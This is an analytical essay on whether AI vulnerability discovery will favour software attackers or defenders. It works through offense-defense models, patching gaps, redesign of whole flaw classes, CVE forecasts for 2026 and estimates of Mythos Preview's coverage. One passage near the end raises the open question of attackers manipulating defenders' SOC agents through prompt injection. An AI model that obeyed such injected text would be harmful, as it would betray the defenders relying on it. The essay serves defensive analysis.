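Most forecasters expect AI to help attackers more for a few years and defenders more after that. Whether they are right depends on how many flaws software contains, how many of those each side finds, and whether people install the fixes. Researchers have decent data only on the last of these. Forecasts of the number of CVEs in 2026 are the only ones that anyone can score properly so far, and they were much too low.

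### Why more searching could help attackers first

The offense-defense balance is how much attackers must spend, compared with defenders, to succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine how it changes when both sides spend more. They compare defense to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is far more than twice as useful.

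For software, they modelled the search for zero-days. An attacker looks for flaws in a program, and so does everyone with an interest in fixing it. If both sides find the same flaw, the defenders fix it and the attacker can't use it. In a simplified form, their formula is:

flaws the attacker keeps = N × a × (1 − d)

N is the number of flaws in the program, a is the share the attacker finds and d is the share the defenders find. Here is an illustration with 1,000 flaws and two sides that search equally well:

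| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker finds | Defenders have found these too | Attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 80% | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 95% | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |

When attackers and defenders have each found few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so further searching by both mostly gives attackers more flaws to use. The danger peaks when each side has found half of the flaws. After that, defenders' new finds remove more of the attackers' usable flaws than the attackers' new finds add.

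The effort of attacking relative to defending follows the same pattern, and attackers have the greatest advantage when defenders have found about half of all flaws. If defenders have found 500 of 1,000 flaws, an attacker has to find two, on average, to get one that is usable, so the defenders have found 250 flaws for each one the attacker finds. If defenders have found 950, the attacker has to find 20, and the ratio falls to 47.5 to one.

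The top row matches an older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who claimed that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find. If so, defenders gain little by looking. In that row, defenders find 50 flaws but deprive the attacker of only 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds at low levels of effort, but in their model the benefit grows as defenders find more flaws.

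More spending on both sides doesn't always favour defence in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. Some of its shots miss, so if both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many get through. Defenders win in the software model only because the number of flaws is finite and a fix always works. The model also leaves out phishing and other attacks that don't need a zero-day. This omission is big because attackers got in through exploits of any kind in only 32% of Mandiant's cases in 2025.

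### From sparse to dense search

Chauvin argues that AI is now moving software from the top of that table towards the bottom. Until recently, people and fuzzers covered so little code that attackers and defenders seldom found the same flaws. Chauvin calls this sparse search. A language model can search almost any project with little preparation, which makes dense search possible for the first time. If defenders eventually found every flaw, attackers would have no zero-days left.

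Chauvin still expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough. Most of the flaws models now find are in software people already use, so each patch reveals a flaw to attackers while many machines still lack the fix.

Chauvin also thinks AI will mostly help attackers once they know about a flaw. In 2025 the catalogue of critical vulnerabilities grew by about 4,000, while CISA added only about 240 to its list of exploited flaws. Chauvin attributes most of this 17-fold gap to attackers' lack of time, and expects the gap to close as models write exploits for attackers.

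The gap doesn't appear to have closed yet. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, which is 45% more than its figure for 2025 but far short of a 17-fold rise. A proper test also needs the number of critical flaws published in 2026, which researchers could get from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset that tracks severity by the organisation reporting each flaw. Lack of time probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because attackers ignored most of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that already had a public exploit or demonstration.

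### If both sides find the same flaws

The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. That may have been roughly true when people did the searching, but Chauvin suspects that an attacker and a defender who search the same code with the same model would find many of the same flaws. This overlap would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe made a similar point about automated tools in 2019, and were therefore unsure which side such tools would help in the short term.

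Attackers can also try to avoid the overlap. They already do this with fuzzing, according to Chauvin, by concentrating on code that they know fuzzers don't reach. These are the two extremes, again with 1,000 flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Unrelated finds | Identical finds | Attacker finds only what defenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 50% | 250 | 0 | 500 |
| 80% | 160 | 0 | 200 |
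| 95% | 47.5 | 0 | 50 |

A head start is also more valuable when attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and both sides use the same model, which always finds the easiest ones first. An attacker who has found 600 has 100 left that the defenders haven't found if they have found 500, and none if they have found 600. If the two sides' finds were unrelated, those 100 extra finds by the defenders would only cut the attacker's stock from 300 to 240. Greater overlap therefore strengthens the case for giving defenders early access to new models, which Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* and Anthropic later did with Mythos Preview.

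The evidence is mixed on whether different searchers find the same flaws. Maintainers had already patched some of the flaws Anthropic found before the company told them. But agents in Shi and colleagues' benchmark often found a different flaw from the recorded one, and other searchers soon found a flaw in curl that Mythos had missed. It would be fairly inexpensive to run one model on the same code many times and publish how often it finds the same flaws.

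### If new code keeps adding flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Real software changes all the time, and even security patches sometimes introduce flaws.

Suppose developers add 200 flaws a year and defenders search all the code once a year. The number of flaws left after each search eventually settles at:

flaws left = new flaws per year × (1 − d) / d

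That leaves 200 flaws if each search finds half of those present, 50 if it finds 80%, and about 11 if it finds 95%. The number never reaches zero, and attackers will know about some of the remaining flaws.

Defenders can improve on this by searching for flaws before release, which Chauvin expects to become normal. If this caught 80% of the new flaws, only 40 a year would reach users. With a yearly search that also found 80%, 10 would remain instead of 50.

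AI could also increase the number of new flaws. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier wrote in April 2026 that programs AI writes on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities, though AI was getting better at writing secure code. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products that need defending. According to Murphy and Stone's summary, Lohn also thinks AI may help developers design safer systems. There is no reliable estimate of either effect yet.

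### If people don't fix the flaws or install the fixes

In the 2019 model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. In practice, someone first has to write a working patch, and someone else has to install it.

Suppose that attackers learn of every flaw from its patch and that each machine has only a share i of the available fixes. The number of flaws attackers can use against an average machine becomes:

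usable flaws = N × a × (1 − d) + N × d × (1 − i)

The second part counts the flaws that defenders have fixed on paper but not on that machine. With 1,000 flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | All fixes installed | 90% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 52.5 | 72.5 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 | 500 |
| 80% | 160 | 240 | 560 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 142.5 | 522.5 |

If machines have only half the fixes, the danger barely falls at the end. These totals overstate the real danger, because attackers ignore most flaws. But they show that organisations that patch slowly may get little of the long-run benefit Chauvin predicts for defenders.

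A shortage of maintainers also delays the benefit. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws but have fixed only 12% of those, the share of Anthropic's open-source reports with a known fix in November. An attacker who also finds 80% would still have about 720 of the 1,000 flaws, compared with 160 if the defenders had fixed everything they found. The code Anthropic scanned could therefore be close to the top row of the first table, even if models have already found most of its flaws.

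Weak patches have a similar effect. If only 60% of fixes work, the attacker gains as both sides find more flaws: it can still use 350 when each side has found half of them, and 409 when each has found 95%. A 60% success rate is probably too low for ordinary flaws, but the best agent in *PatchBench* fixed about that share of the hard ones.

### Removing whole kinds of flaws

These calculations all assume that defenders find and fix flaws one at a time. Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that this can't work when a new technique reveals far more flaws than people can handle. Gaynor thinks teams should change their code so that common kinds of flaw can't occur.

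Gaynor once helped a team with an old web application in which every database query was open to attack. The code pasted whatever visitors typed into each query, so visitors could insert their own database commands. The team wrote one function that handled visitors' input safely and switched every query to it, rather than reviewing the queries individually. An automatic check then rejected any new code that accessed the database another way. This permanently fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two.

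This lowers N in the formula. If 600 of the 1,000 flaws belong to kinds that a redesign can remove, the attacker's peak stock falls from 250 to 100, and nobody has to find those 600 flaws first. The redesign also stops developers from adding more flaws of those kinds. Gaynor says that six of the ten leading causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, including the top three, could be dealt with this way. The earlier design change that closed one escape route from Firefox's sandbox brought a similar benefit.

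Gaynor suggests that overloaded teams make time for a redesign by accepting somewhat slower fixes for individual flaws. This could be dangerous for flaws that attackers exploit quickly, such as those in PaperCut. But CISA found that few of US agencies' vulnerabilities were that urgent, so most teams could probably delay other fixes without much risk. Gaynor's approach is harder to apply to software that nobody maintains, and customers still have to install the redesigned version.

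### Will defenders win in the end?

Lohn concludes that AI won't favour either attackers or defenders across the board. Lohn drew on earlier writing about cyber conflict to list nine reasons to expect an advantage for attackers and nine for defenders. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and they don't have to keep anything running. Defenders design the networks they protect and can watch what happens in them. AI strengthens some of these advantages and weakens others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also left open which side would benefit more.

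Lohn's lists include both that attackers need only one success and that they have to get through every layer of defence. These reasons seem to contradict each other, but they can both be true. For example, if an attacker has an average of three usable flaws per layer, the chance of having at least one in every layer is about 95% for a system with one layer and 86% for a system with three. If defenders reduce the average to half a flaw per layer, the chance falls to 39% for one layer and 6% for three. Extra layers therefore do little while flaws are plentiful and help most once defenders have found nearly all of them.

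Guo and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, with defenders able to catch up later if they coordinated well. When they wrote in 2025, AI-driven scams and phishing were already common, but most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research. Attackers have since used AI against software outside research, as they feared, in the PaperCut campaign and the automated attacks that Google described. The number of exploited flaws has also risen, which fits their forecast, but exploitation data don't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

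Schneier thinks the winner will be "the defense eventually, probably". The prediction applies most strongly to systems that their makers can test and update quickly, such as phones, browsers and major internet services, while cars, fridges, electrical transformers and old banking systems are much harder to patch. Schneier expects a few years of constant hacks before things settle, and recommends putting equipment that nobody can patch behind strict, regularly updated firewalls.

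In his essay on instant software, Schneier also listed uncertainties that could change the outcome. One was whether AI could find flaws in commercial software without the source code. The PaperCut attack suggests that it can, at least when a patch shows where to look. Another was whether attackers could manipulate the AI systems that defenders rely on. The few tests of prompt injection against SOC agents don't settle whether attackers can do this. If they can, better defensive AI won't be enough by itself.

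Attackers can also reuse one exploit against many victims. Schneier thinks defenders could similarly avoid repeating work by sharing what they find, but otherwise each would have to do its own search. The balance therefore depends partly on how defenders organise, which better models alone won't change.

### What each forecast depends on

Few of these forecasts come with a number or a date. Each does depend heavily on something that researchers could measure:

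| Forecast | Most important quantity | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Dafoe: attackers gain first, then defenders | Share of all flaws that defenders have found and fixed | Nobody knows how many flaws exist |
| Chauvin: rough years in 2026–27, then an advantage for defence | Time to patch | Verizon's median rose to 43 days before the surge in AI-found flaws |
| Chauvin: attackers will use nearly every serious flaw | Exploited flaws as a share of critical ones | About 6% in 2025 |
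| Guo and colleagues: attackers gain more at first | Attacker uplift, compared with the gain to defenders | Trials cover defenders but hardly any real attackers |
| Schneier: defence probably wins | Share of systems that owners can patch quickly | High for phones and browsers, low for industrial equipment |
| Gaynor: fixing flaws one by one can't suffice | Share of exploited flaws that a redesign would prevent | Six of the ten leading causes in 2025 |
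| Lohn: no single answer | Results for each kind of attacker and target | Very few studies separate them |

### The CVE forecasts

In February 2026, FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, predicted about 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). By the middle of the year it had raised the prediction to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The count passed 66,000 in September (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, 2026) and 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

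With seven weeks of the year left, the total was already more than two thirds above the February prediction and about half above the revised one. The February forecast's wide range was more useful, since it includes 100,000. Computer Weekly (2026) explains that FIRST had adopted a new method that made a rise from the previous year more likely than a fall.

Even that range will probably turn out too narrow. Zero Day Clock, a public vulnerability tracker, counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year, and VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November. The difference between those counts amounts to about 570 new CVEs a day. An average of just over 364 a day for the rest of the year would exceed the top of the range, 117,673. The two trackers may count slightly differently, but CVE.ICU's lower total leads to the same conclusion unless publication slows sharply in December. A single miss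 wouldn't discredit the method, because a 90% range should miss about one year in ten.

The revised forecast is the more instructive failure because FIRST made it after the surge had begun. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, arrived at almost the same total, 65,632, and gave monthly figures. The projection for August was 5,499, but Google counted 10,740. Gamblin assumed that publication would continue much as before, and warned only that the total could be lower if GitHub or VulnCheck, which were both adding many records, slowed down. Forecasts based on past counts tend to fail when a new way of finding flaws spreads within months, and the expectation that attackers' advantage will end after 2027 could be wrong for similar reasons.

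But FIRST's misses don't show whether attackers or defenders are winning. A new CVE may mean that defenders found a flaw before any attacker did, or that attackers now have something new to exploit. Zero Day Clock adds that CVE totals have grown partly because more organisations are allowed to issue the numbers. The yearly total has more than doubled, and it has surely grown faster than the number of flaws in software.

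### Did Mythos find most of the severe flaws?

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they covered. This matters more for the offense-defense balance. If he is right, defenders of that code know about more than half of its severe flaws, so once the fixes are in place, further searching should help them more than it helps attackers.

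Chauvin concludes that no later model will ever find as many existing flaws as Mythos did. That doesn't quite follow, because the 70–80% includes flaws that people, fuzzers and earlier models had already found. If earlier methods had found 55% of the severe flaws and Mythos another 20%, a later model could still find more than Mythos did among the remaining 25%. Chauvin's conclusion also requires that most of this code had hardly been searched before, which is plausible for many small projects but not for Firefox or curl.

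Later discoveries could test Chauvin's estimate. In May, Anthropic estimated that its open-source scans had found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. If those were 70–80% of the total, 1,000 to 1,700 remained. That range is rough because it leaves out flaws that earlier methods had found, and Anthropic's figure may be too high. But if later searches of the same code found 3,000 more serious flaws, Chauvin's estimate would be hard to defend.

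Anthropic's list of candidate flaws grew by almost 15,000 between May and November. That doesn't refute Chauvin, because the new candidates include minor flaws and may come from newly scanned projects or newly written code. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which projects Mythos had already searched, how severe the later findings were and whether the faulty code was present during the earlier searches. For open-source projects, the public change history usually shows when a flaw entered the code, but Anthropic would have to supply the dates of its scans.

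The flaws found later in curl fit Chauvin's estimate so far, since none of those described publicly was severe. But curl has been searched so heavily that it can't represent the thousand other programs.

Researchers could also estimate the total from the overlap between two searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

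estimated total = first search's finds × second search's finds / flaws found by both

If two searches each find 700 severe flaws and 490 of those flaws turn up in both, the estimated total is 1,000, and each search found 70%. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but two similar models may miss the same flaws. If they each found 700 of the 1,000 flaws but had 650 in common, the estimated total would be about 754, and each search would seem to have found 93%. A fair test should therefore compare a model's findings with those of people, fuzzers or a very different model.

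Tests with planted flaws avoid this problem because the researchers know how many there are to find. In DARPA's competition, the seven systems together found 86% of the planted flaws. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of review, so a high score would be weaker support for Chauvin than a long run of later searches that found nothing severe.
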